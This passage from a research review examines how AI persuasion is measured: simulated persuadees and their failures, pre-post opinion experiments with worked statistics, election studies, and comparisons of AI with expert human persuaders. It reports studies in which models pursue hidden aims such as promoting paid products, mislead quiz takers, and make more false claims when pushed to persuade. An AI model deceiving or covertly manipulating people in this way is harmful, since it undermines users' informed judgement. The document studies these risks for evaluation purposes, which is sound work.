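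For GPT-5.5 this comes to (0.589 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.178, and for GPT-4o-mini it is 0.079. By the usual convention, both count as "slight" agreement.

The errors ran in different directions for different models. The published error rates imply that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 only about 33%. A persuader could therefore look more than twice as effective just because testers chose Gemini rather than GLM-4.7 to play the persuadee.

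A panel of models would not necessarily solve the problem, because the models agreed with one another much more than any of them agreed with people. Real posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply introduced new material, whereas the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. Testers who relied on them might underrate an emotionally manipulative persuader, the kind safety researchers particularly want to catch.

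Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found an even more basic fault in simulated persuadees. The simulated persuadees talked either to GPT-5 or to a "naive" persuader that only repeated a sentence of the form "This proposition is true". When an ordinary language model played the persuadee, its belief moved an average of 7.6 points more on a 100-point scale in response to the repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one example about internet censorship, its belief rose from 2.7% to 3.0% under GPT-5 and to 92% under the naive persuader.

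This fault also distorted the ranking of persuaders. Moore and colleagues compared the naive persuader with five leading models, in 405 conversations for each combination of persuader and simulated persuadee. The naive persuader ranked second of six with the ordinary simulated persuadee, and first when the persuadee's prompt described a structure of related beliefs.

They also built an alternative simulated persuadee around a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs whose probabilities change by fixed rules when evidence arrives. For example, an argument that short videos damage attention can raise the persuadee's belief that social media makes people stupid. A language model breaks the persuader's message into separate claims and writes the replies, while the network determines how far the beliefs move. The naive persuader came last with this persuadee.

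That is an improvement, but the network is not yet a substitute for people. Its conversations scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and about 65 for the ordinary simulation, but a language model gave those scores. When the researchers compared predicted beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar views, the network's error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly the same as the 0.145 for both alternatives. That comparison covered a single proposition, and Moore and colleagues treat it as a pilot.

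Models do somewhat better when they read a conversation and predict its effect. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, and in some conditions gave GPT-4o a hidden aim, such as promoting paid products. Participants rated a related belief before and after the conversation. Four language models then read each transcript and the first rating, and predicted the second. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

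These predictions contain some information about who changed their mind, but not enough to replace asking the participants. The best model's typical error was about 20 points on the 100-point scale. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so guessing the average change for everybody would have been only slightly worse. Giving the models each participant's demographic details and personality scores did not consistently improve the predictions.

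Shen and colleagues also had GPT-4o apply scoring methods from earlier research to the same conversations. A general persuasiveness rating had a correlation of only 0.137 with the size of the belief change. The other scores, mostly for deception or manipulative tactics, had correlations close to zero. Those methods may still detect manipulative language well, but they don't show whether that language changed people's beliefs.

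### Testing whether a model will try

Simulated persuadees are easier to defend when a test measures what the persuader does. The Attempt to Persuade Eval, from the work by Kowal and colleagues on harmful topics described earlier, measures how often a model tries to persuade, whether or not it succeeds. The simulated persuadee only has to keep the conversation going, because a model that argues for a dangerous conspiracy theory has made an attempt even if its partner reacts unrealistically.

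PersuSafety, another benchmark of this kind, records whether a model refuses an unethical persuasion task and which unethical strategies it uses if it accepts.

The simulated persuadee can still distort the results. If it gives in immediately, the model may never apply the pressure it would use on a stubborn person, and if it behaves unnaturally, the model may detect that it is being tested. More fundamentally, these benchmarks measure what a model tends to do, not how well it changes people's beliefs. In Shen and colleagues' data, how far a participant's belief moved had almost no relationship to whether GPT-4o detected one of PersuSafety's unethical strategies in the conversation.

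### Making cheap scores count as evidence

The main argument for cheap tests is that a developer can repeat them on dozens of versions of a model during training, but could not recruit thousands of people to test each one. Broockman and colleagues needed more than 23,000 participants to estimate the effects of 172 short messages, whereas 1,000 rounds of MakeMePay require no participants. A crude measure can still detect a large change. On ChangeMyView, OpenAI placed GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at the 38th percentile, far below its 2024 models, which were between the 80th and 90th percentiles.

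But a rising score is informative only if what raises the score also persuades people. The naive persuader's success shows how badly a test can fail to meet this condition. The risk is greater when developers train a model against a simulated persuadee, as in the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model described in the previous section. Some of that model's gains might carry over to people, and some might come from exploiting weaknesses that people don't have, but scores from simulated persuadees cannot separate the two.

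To find out whether a stand-in test works, researchers would have to run the same persuaders through it and through a randomised experiment on people, then check whether both rank them in the same order. They need to test a reasonably large set, because two unrelated tests would rank three persuaders in the same order by chance one time in six, but five only one time in 120. The set should also include a deliberately bad persuader, like Moore and colleagues' naive one, which a sound test ought to rank last.

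*Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* drew on 317 studies of human messages, covering 22 kinds of variation between messages, and found that the messages' relative effectiveness was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This supports measuring attitudes when behaviour is impractical to measure. It does not support using ratings, because attitudes, intentions and behaviour all record an effect on the person being persuaded. It also does not settle whether attitudes can stand in for behaviour when AI does the persuading, since the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues found no such match between changing attitudes and getting signatures.

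A stand-in that ranks models in the right order would be enough to track progress between them, but setting a safety threshold also requires converting its scores into opinion change. A developer would have to know, for instance, that ten more points on the stand-in usually mean about two more percentage points of opinion change, and how much that varies by topic and audience. Moore and colleagues sensibly suggest judging the remaining error against the difference between two real people who began with similar beliefs, because no simulation can be expected to predict a person perfectly.

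The check would need repeating as models change. If researchers worked out a conversion using models that persuade by listing facts, it might fail for one that persuades by flattery, especially if the simulated person responds weakly to emotion. Developers could save money by reusing existing experiments on people that compare several models, and running the stand-in test on those models with the same topics and instructions.

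## Measuring opinion change in controlled experiments

Opinion-shift experiments directly measure how a conversation changes real people's opinions. Researchers also call them pre-post experiments because participants state their opinion before and after the conversation.

### The order of events

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three pre-post experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran on UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. When *Science* published it in December 2025, they believed it was the largest study of AI persuasion to date. As in the UK policy chats described at the start, participants gave a rating, were randomly assigned to a condition, had a conversation and then gave a second rating.

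Participants first passed a short writing test and read a consent form, which told them that they might talk to an AI model. Software randomly assigned each person a political issue. Participants rated three statements about the issue and explained their view in their own words. The software then randomly assigned them to a control group, which had no persuasive conversation, or to one of many treatment groups. The treatment groups differed in the model, its training and its persuasion strategy. In most of them, the model argued over two to ten exchanges for a stance the researchers had chosen in advance. The average conversation lasted nine minutes.

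Participants give the first rating before the treatment, so the conversation cannot have influenced it. Researchers can therefore safely use it in the analysis, where it is very valuable.

### From ratings to an effect

Researchers usually estimate the effect with a linear regression, which finds the numbers that make an equation fit the ratings as closely as possible:

final rating = α + β × first rating + γ(issue) + τ × condition + ε

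"Condition" is 1 for someone in the persuasive group and 0 for someone in the control group, so τ is the average treatment effect. β measures how closely final ratings follow first ratings. γ is a separate constant for each issue, because some statements start out more popular than others. α is the baseline for everyone, and ε is the part of a person's answer that the other terms don't explain.

Suppose 1,000 people rate a proposal for free night buses. Half then chat with an AI system that argues for the buses, and the other half chat with the same system about cooking. There is only one issue, so γ drops out.

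| Group | People | Average first rating | Average final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chat | 500 | 49 | 57 |
| Neutral chat | 500 | 51 | 52 |

The final ratings differ by 5 points. That understates the effect, because the persuasive group happened to start 2 points lower. Subtracting each group's own starting point gives 8 − 1 = 7, which goes slightly too far. A first rating is partly a matter of mood or a careless click, so a group that starts low by chance would drift some of the way back without any persuasion. If β is 0.8, the regression corrects for 80% of the gap:

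τ = (57 − 52) − 0.8 × (49 − 51) = 6.6 percentage points

The first rating also makes the estimate more precise. If final ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8 with first ratings, the spread that remains after the adjustment is 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15 points. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance between repetitions, is then:

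15 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.95

The 95% confidence interval is 6.6 ± 1.96 × 0.95, or about 4.7 to 8.5 percentage points. Without the first ratings, it would be 5 ± 3.1, or about 1.9 to 8.1, and the researchers would need almost three times as many people to get an interval as narrow as the first.

### Anthropic's early version

In April 2024, Anthropic published a simpler experiment, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument of about 250 words in its favour, and rated their support again. The score was the final rating minus the first. Anthropic compared five of its own models with human writers on 56 claims, mostly about subjects on which few people have firm views, such as rules for space exploration. Scores rose with each generation of models, and those for Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model at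 the time, did not differ significantly from the human writers' scores.

Chen and colleagues find faults in how Anthropic ran this experiment. People who read human-written arguments were much more likely to be repeat participants than people who read AI-written ones, so the two groups may have differed in more than what they read. Anthropic also averaged scores across all claims before comparing humans with models, instead of comparing them claim by claim. If either humans or models had more ratings on claims where readers were easier to persuade, they would look more persuasive than they were. Chen and colleagues could not tell from Anthropic's description whether the way it assigned readers ruled this out.

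The control was weak as well. Anthropic showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the temperature at which water freezes, and found that almost nobody changed their view. This shows that participants were not clicking at random, but not how far they would shift on an open question just to please the researchers. Someone happy to raise their rating by a point on space policy may still refuse to deny that water freezes at 0°C. The later experiments are far larger and have better comparison groups, and no conclusion about current models depends on Anthropic's scores.

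### What made models more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 issues and found an average effect of 9.4 percentage points. Because they randomised both the treatment and its details, they could estimate how much each detail added to the effect.

| Change to the AI system | Added effect (pp) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
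| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 candidate replies, open-source models | 2.3 |
| Further training on successful conversations, open-source models | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information about the persuadee | 0.4 |

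The estimate for computation comes from a line fitted through 17 models, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 2.1 pp. It is best supported for the open-source models, which the researchers all trained for conversation in the same way. Among models that companies trained by their own methods, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. GPT-4o's March 2025 version shifted people's opinions by 11.8 pp, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), although both were probably much larger.

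The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the 3.5 pp gap between them presumably comes from post-training, the work a developer does on a model after its initial training. A hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 pp, according to the fitted line. A developer who retests for persuasion only when it builds a larger model could therefore miss a bigger increase in persuasiveness from a routine update to an existing one.

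Training open-source models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made almost no difference to their persuasiveness, although Clymer and colleagues rate this elicitation method most highly. Choosing among candidate replies worked much better, and made Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Personal information added no more than one point under any of the three methods the researchers tried, but this may not show how much AI could influence a particular person.

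A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved people's opinions by 6.9 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points further. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues describe earlier studies with that result as smaller, and a small study can easily miss a difference of three or four points.

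### Facts, true and false

The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions. The instruction to present facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that political scientists had developed for human persuaders did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's own views at length.

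This suggests that Chen and colleagues' chatbot, whose instructions relied heavily on canvassers' training materials, may have had smaller effects than the same model could achieve with a prompt that favoured evidence. But this is only a suspicion, because the two teams studied different countries, issues and models.

Hackenburg and colleagues then used GPT-4o to identify every checkable factual claim in the conversations, 466,769 in all. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim per conversation was associated with 0.30 percentage points more opinion change. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness across all conditions tested, and 75% among the models that companies had trained themselves.

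This is strong evidence that models which make more claims are more persuasive, but weaker evidence that the claims are the cause, because an instruction to use evidence probably also changes the length, tone and structure of a reply. A cleaner test would vary only the number of claims.

Messages with more claims also contained more false ones. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and 81% of claims scored above 50. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use facts. That version was about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than its less persuasive predecessor. Choosing the most persuasive replies reduced accuracy in the open-source models too, by 2.2 percentage points. The scoring looks reasonably sound, since it correlated at 0.84 with the ratings of two professional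 fact-checkers. However, they checked only 198 messages, all from one version of GPT-4o.

It is less clear whether falsehood itself persuades. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, a senior researcher on the study, says, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The data give him some support, since conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Telling one model to fabricate information also didn't make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In Anthropic's study, by contrast, the prompt that allowed models to invent facts and sources was the most persuasive of the four.

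The researchers also estimated how persuasive AI could be if someone combined everything that worked. They used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be the most persuasive, based on the AI model, its training, its instructions and its use of personal information. They made each prediction without using the conversation being predicted, so a conversation could not be selected just because it had happened to succeed. In those 500 conversations, the average effect was 15.9 percentage points, and it was 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The AI models made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate.

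The newest models in these experiments date from spring 2025 and are well behind current ones. Post-training had a large effect on the results, and companies do not disclose how they do it, so researchers cannot safely predict how a new model would perform without testing it.

### Voters in three elections

It may be easier to change someone's opinion on a policy they have never had to take a side on than to change their vote. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish national elections. They randomly assigned each participant to a model that promoted one of the two leading candidates. More than 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles took part, according to the website The Doctor Will See You Now.

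On a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates, the model that promoted Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one that promoted Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The same website reports shifts of about ten points in Canada and Poland.

Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows how much more often people chose a candidate after talking to that candidate's advocate than after talking to the rival's.

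| Country | Candidate the model promoted | Difference in stated votes for that candidate (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

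Every effect is above zero, which is impressive for one short chat about an election people already heard about daily. But these figures are not comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' 9.4 pp, because they compare people who talked to opposing advocates, and nobody had a neutral conversation. If one advocate adds 2 points to Harris's support and the other takes 1 point away, the difference is 3 points, although neither advocate changed support by that much. In the United States, stated votes for Harris rose by 2.1 pp from before to after a chat with her advocate, and stated votes for Trump rose by 1.4 pp after a chat with his.

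The smaller American effects fit the idea that opinions about very familiar candidates are harder to change, but the experiments cannot confirm it because the countries also had different party systems and the experiments gave the models different strategies. The American analysis of vote choice was also exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it before they saw the data.

The experiments offer some evidence that facts contribute to persuasion. In Canada, stated votes for Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after an ordinary conversation with a chatbot advocating for him, but by only 2.5 points when the researchers told the model to avoid facts and evidence. The same restriction made no significant difference to vote choice for Carney or for either Polish candidate. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that the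 chatbots were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions.

### Participants who try to please

Participants who have just heard nine minutes of argument for free night buses can guess which way the researchers expect them to move the opinion slider. If they move it that way to be helpful, the experiment records a change of opinion that never happened. Psychologists call this a demand effect. It was a particular risk in Lin and colleagues' study because participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's (2025) summary. Comparing the two groups could have doubled the error, because participants trying to be helpful would have moved in opposite directions.

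An active control, such as the cooking chat, removes some of this error. Chen and colleagues used a weaker control, because their comparison group watched an unrelated video while the treatment group typed messages to a chatbot. If chatting itself makes people more agreeable than watching a video does, the measured persuasion effect would include that difference.

Having the control group chat about a neutral topic does not fully remove the effect of participants' wish to please. Someone who has been talking about cooking does not know which answer on night buses would please anyone, while someone who has just heard arguments about night buses may. Comparisons between two persuasive treatments are more trustworthy. Participants had no obvious way to tell which version of GPT-4o they were talking to, and a wish to please would have raised the ratings for both, so it is unlikely to have produced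 the 3.5 pp gap between them. It could more easily have inflated the full 11.8 pp effect.

Researchers can also ask participants for their opinions again later, when they have less reason to be polite. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, so a good part of it was not momentary politeness. The rest may have faded because participants forgot the arguments or because they no longer felt the need to be polite.

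### Participants who leave

Random assignment makes groups comparable only if the researchers can measure everyone they assigned. People who dislike being lectured by a chatbot may quit, leaving a group that is unusually receptive. A difference between groups in the rate of missing answers is a warning sign. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, final ratings were missing for 0.2% of the people assigned to the unrelated video, 0.8% of those assigned to the chatbot that presented itself as an AI, and 2.3% of those assigned to the chatbot that posed as a teacher.

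Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, show how much uneven dropout could bias the result. The researcher removes people from the group that kept more of its members until both groups have lost the same share, first removing those with the highest ratings and then, in a separate calculation, those with the lowest. The method assumes that the treatment could make people leave but could not make anyone stay who would otherwise have left.

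Suppose 15 of the 500 people in the persuasive night-bus chat had quit, so the average of 57 came from the other 485. Nobody left the cooking chat, which averaged 52. Removing 15 people who had answered 100 from the cooking group would lower its average to 50.5, and removing 15 who had answered 0 would raise it to 53.6. The simple difference of 5 points could therefore be anywhere from 3.4 to 6.5, before allowing for chance. If 100 people had quit, the range would be roughly −4 to 14, and the study could not show that the chat had any effect.

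Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments after assignment, with some signs that the rate varied between conditions. The main results held when the researchers replaced each missing final rating with the person's first rating, which assumes the conversation had no effect. This check is less strict than Lee bounds because it doesn't account for the possibility that the AI system lowered some people's support for the policy. But so few people left that this would make little difference. If 3.5% of a group had each moved 20 points in the wrong direction before leaving, an effect of 9.4 pp would fall to 8.4 pp.

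Many more people drop out before follow-up surveys. About a third of Chen and colleagues' participants did not return after five weeks, though the share was similar in every group (32% to 36%).

### No room to move

People who start at the top of a scale cannot move any higher. Lin and colleagues met this ceiling effect when they asked people how likely they were to vote, because at least half of the Harris and Trump supporters had said 100% before the chat. Among Trump supporters who started below 100%, the stated likelihood of voting was 4.0 points higher after a chat with Trump's advocate than after a chat with Harris's. Among those who started at 100%, the difference was 0.8 points. The corresponding figures for Harris supporters were 5.2 and 0.5 points. An average over all supporters would therefore understate the models' effect on those who could still raise their answer.

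Because people near the ends of a scale have little room to move, researchers can choose questions on which people start near the middle, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for their first set of ten issues, or report results by starting point. Results reported by starting point can mislead, however. In Canada, among Carney supporters whose stated likelihood of voting began below 100%, it rose by 5.4 points after a chat with a chatbot advocating for him. Among those who began at 100%, it fell by 1.2 points. Some of this pattern would have appeared without a chatbot, because people who give a low answer once tend to give a higher one next time, and people at 100% can only stay or fall. These changes therefore don't by themselves show that the chatbot motivated hesitant supporters and slightly discouraged committed ones. Comparing the two experimental groups of Carney supporters removes this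 drift, and the difference between them was only 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.8 to 2.7.

### The choice of issues

The same chatbot's persuasive effect can vary widely by issue. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, a chatbot raised the share of people who supported a position by 6.0 percentage points for transgender people's use of restrooms, 12.5 for keeping the federal minimum wage where it was, and 20.3 for lower college tuition for undocumented immigrants. A team that studied only the tuition issue could have reported an effect more than three times as large as a team that studied only restroom use.

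A confidence interval from a study of one issue doesn't show how much the effect might vary between issues, because it accounts only for chance in who took part. The best protection is to test many issues chosen by a stated rule. Hackenburg and colleagues collected topics from the pollster YouGov, had GPT-4o write further stances across 15 policy areas, and removed any that were unclear or inappropriate. This left 697 stances, which they used alongside the original ten.

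The researchers' long list of topics excludes any that name individual people, so their average does not cover opinions about politicians. Lin and colleagues' results from the United States suggest that applying the average to those opinions would be risky.

### Who takes part

Paid online volunteers are not a cross-section of the public. Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their sample to match the UK census for age, sex and education, and the results barely changed. They also cite earlier research in which experiments on such volunteers and on representative samples gave strongly correlated results. They are therefore more confident about which methods work best than about the exact size of any effect.

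The total of 76,977 participants counts many people more than once, because only 42,357 different people took part across the three experiments. People who have already been in a study of AI persuasion may be more wary than newcomers, or quicker to work out what the researchers are testing.

Weighting cannot correct for people's willingness to discuss politics with a machine, which is probably the trait that matters most. Chen and colleagues advertised their chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to it. Participants from Prolific had typically written four messages, but 59% of the people who came through the advertisement wrote nothing, so they saw only the chatbot's greeting, which contained no argument.

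A well-run experiment estimates the effect of a conversation on people who agreed to have one. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 percentage points, and the design gives good reason to believe the conversations caused most of it.

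## Comparing AI with lay and expert human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues' 9.4 percentage points are the difference between hearing an AI system argue for a policy and hearing no argument, so they don't show whether a person could have done as well in the same nine minutes. If an ordinary volunteer could, the AI system mainly makes persuasion cheaper, but if nobody could, it gives whoever runs it an ability they couldn't have hired. To find out, researchers put human persuaders through the same experiment.

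### Choosing the opponent

The statement that AI is "more persuasive than humans" means little until someone says which humans, and what they were doing. Each comparator answers a different question:

- Static text, such as a 200-word message, shows what conversation adds.
- A campaign advertisement shows whether a campaign would gain by switching to a chatbot.
- A crowd worker, someone who does small paid tasks online, shows whether AI could replace the cheap labour that an influence operation might otherwise employ.
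- A crowd worker with a bonus for success shows whether AI still does better when the human has a reason to try.
- An expert shows whether AI exceeds what a well-funded campaign could already buy.

When assessing the risk of AI persuasion, the natural comparison is with whoever would do the persuading if AI were unavailable. In a fraud case, that would be a practised fraudster, but none of the experiments below recruited one.

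### Averages that found parity

In an early meta-analysis, *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, Huang and Wang (2023) pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. AI communicators were as persuasive as humans overall, but less effective at changing what people intended to do. The communicators included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors, and the paper appeared less than a year after ChatGPT, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

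Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, considered only experiments that set a large language model directly against human communicators. They found seven, with 17,422 participants and 12 usable comparisons. Because the experiments used different scales, they converted each result to Hedges' g:

g ≈ (average outcome with AI − average outcome with humans) / standard deviation of outcomes

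The exact formula also corrects slightly for small samples. The pooled result was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that would put AI half a point ahead, with an interval from about −1 to 2 points. An earlier version of the analysis, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, covered eight studies and found a pooled result of 0.01.

The average difference is near zero probably because AI persuades better than humans in some settings and worse in others, rather than about equally well in all of them. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance.

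They then looked for the source of those differences. The model, the format (a single message or a conversation) and the topic together explained 82% of the variation between studies, though none of them explained a significant amount alone. In this combined analysis, AI's performance relative to humans was 0.49 higher in conversations than in single messages, on the same scale. It was also 0.22 higher on health than on politics, and 0.24 higher for GPT-4 models than for Claude 3 models.

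These figures deserve little weight. The same analysis ranks GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe and suggests that it fitted noise. It estimates six numbers from 12 data points, and Hölbling and colleagues warn of overfitting. Among the studies they list, only GPT-4 appears in both formats, and its conversations were all about politics while its single messages were all about health. Separating the effect of format from that of topic therefore requires assuming that topic matters equally for every model.

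Hölbling and colleagues also didn't record how skilled the human persuaders were or what they earned, so their analysis can't be used to tell whether AI's advantage shrinks against better human persuaders. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two comparisons measured only how effective people thought a message was, which is a poor guide to whether it changed their minds. The pooled figure fairly summarizes the early studies, but it is little help in predicting how a current model would compare with a particular kind of human persuader.

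### Crowd workers with a reason to try

One of those seven studies, *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave its human persuaders a financial reason to succeed. American participants answered ten quiz questions, each with two possible answers, while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. For each question, the persuader was told to argue for either the right or wrong answer. The quiz takers knew the advice might mislead them. The 50 most persuasive humans each won £10, twice the basic fee, and the most accurate quiz takers won the same.

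Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader argued for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Since about half the arguments were for the right answer, someone who ignored the persuader would still have "complied" about 50% of the time. Claude raised compliance above that baseline by about 17.5 points and humans by about 10, a larger relative difference than between the raw rates.

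The accuracy results were similar. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Honest advice raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it came from Claude and by 7.8 when it came from a human. Misleading advice from Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, about twice the 7.8-point drop caused by humans who were trying to mislead for money. Claude's advantage with honest advice was less secure, because it stopped being significant once the researchers dropped 12 questions that nearly everyone could answer alone.

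The result also depended on the model. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was more persuasive than the humans only when it argued for wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because the human figures came from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human.

Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first quiz question and fell by roughly one point per question, while human persuasiveness held steady. On that trend, only about four points would have remained by question ten. Almost all the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, which suggests that people learned to distrust it after it had confidently told them something false. A single-conversation study can't detect this kind of learning. People's awareness that they were talking to a machine may have mattered less. About half of those who chatted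 with a human believed they were talking to an AI system, and they complied no less than the others, though this comparison was small and exploratory.

Claude also wrote far more than humans did, about 70 words per question compared with 14, despite instructions to be very concise. The paper tests whether word count, emotional tone or expressions of certainty explained its lead. When all the measures were analysed together, only "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally", had a statistically significant role, and they accounted for only about 1.4 points of compliance. The estimate for word count was larger, at 4.8 points, but too imprecise to rule out zero. The data therefore don't settle whether Claude was more persuasive because it sounded certain or because it wrote more.

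### Raising the standard of the humans

A £10 bonus may make crowd workers try harder, but it doesn't make them more skilled. Belluzzo and colleagues tested experienced debaters and found that Llama 3.1 performed about as well, but they mainly measured how raters judged the debates. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with four different groups of human persuaders by measuring opinion change. They used several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and instructed them to prioritize information, the strategy that had worked best in the 19-model study.

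| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect against a neutral chat (pp) | AI's lead (pp) | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top 10% | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| 87 selected crowd workers | £24 an hour; bonuses of about £8 a conversation; prizes of up to £1,000; three hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; bonuses of about £8.50 a conversation; the same prizes; eight hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
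| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; the same prizes; seven days to prepare | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

The selected crowd workers were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. Every debater had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted on which ten policy positions to use, so they expected to argue those positions well. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

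AI's effect was about 13 points throughout, nearly three times that of ordinary crowd workers but only about one and a half times that of the debaters. Researchers who tested only crowd workers would have reported an AI lead of eight points, but its lead over the best-prepared humans in the first round was less than five.

Expertise in one setting may not carry over to the one being tested. The canvassers did no better at this task than the tournament winners, perhaps because the canvassers were used to speaking rather than typing, or because they had less help preparing and no bonus for each success.

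The size of the debaters' gap also depends on which AI conversations they are compared with. They trailed AI's average over three studies by 4.6 points, but trailed the AI conversations in their own study by 6.0 points. The second figure is arguably better, because random assignment took place within each study.

Averages could hide a few people who persuade as well as AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two studies. The highest was 9.9 points, while AI averaged 13.9. These individual estimates are very noisy, however. Debaters in the first study held about 18 conversations each. If the adjusted ratings have the same 15-point spread as in the night-bus example, an average over 18 conversations has a standard error of about 3.5 points. To reduce this noise, the researchers pulled each person's estimate towards their group's average, which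 makes extreme estimates rarer. Without that step, three of 318 estimates were significantly above AI's average, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if everyone were exactly as good as AI. The studies could still have missed an outstanding persuader, but such people are evidently uncommon even among champions.

### Coaching the debaters

People have become better at board games by studying AI systems that beat them, and persuaders might do the same. Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back, and 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could:

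- practise against the AI system that had beaten them and read its instructions;
- reread their own conversations, each marked with how far the other person's opinion had moved;
- choose any moment in a past conversation and see what the AI system would have written instead.

The debaters' messages grew by 19%, and their checkable factual claims per conversation rose by about 54%. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so there may have been no gain. The coached debaters had the largest effect of any human group, at 9.7 points, and still trailed AI by 4.1 points.

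Eight hours is not long, and this experiment can't rule out larger gains from months of practice. But no coaching could make people write as fast as the AI models, which averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second. Debaters in the first study averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

### Slowing the AI down

In the second study, the researchers also ran AI models that had to write at human speed and length. They drew each reply's delay at random around an average of 92 seconds. Length was harder to control, because models followed instructions about word count only loosely. The researchers therefore set a new target each day:

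day's target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations completed. If the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 60 by the halfway point, its next target would be (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words. The method matched the average length across the whole study, not the length of each message.

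Under these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted models in the same study were 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed ones.

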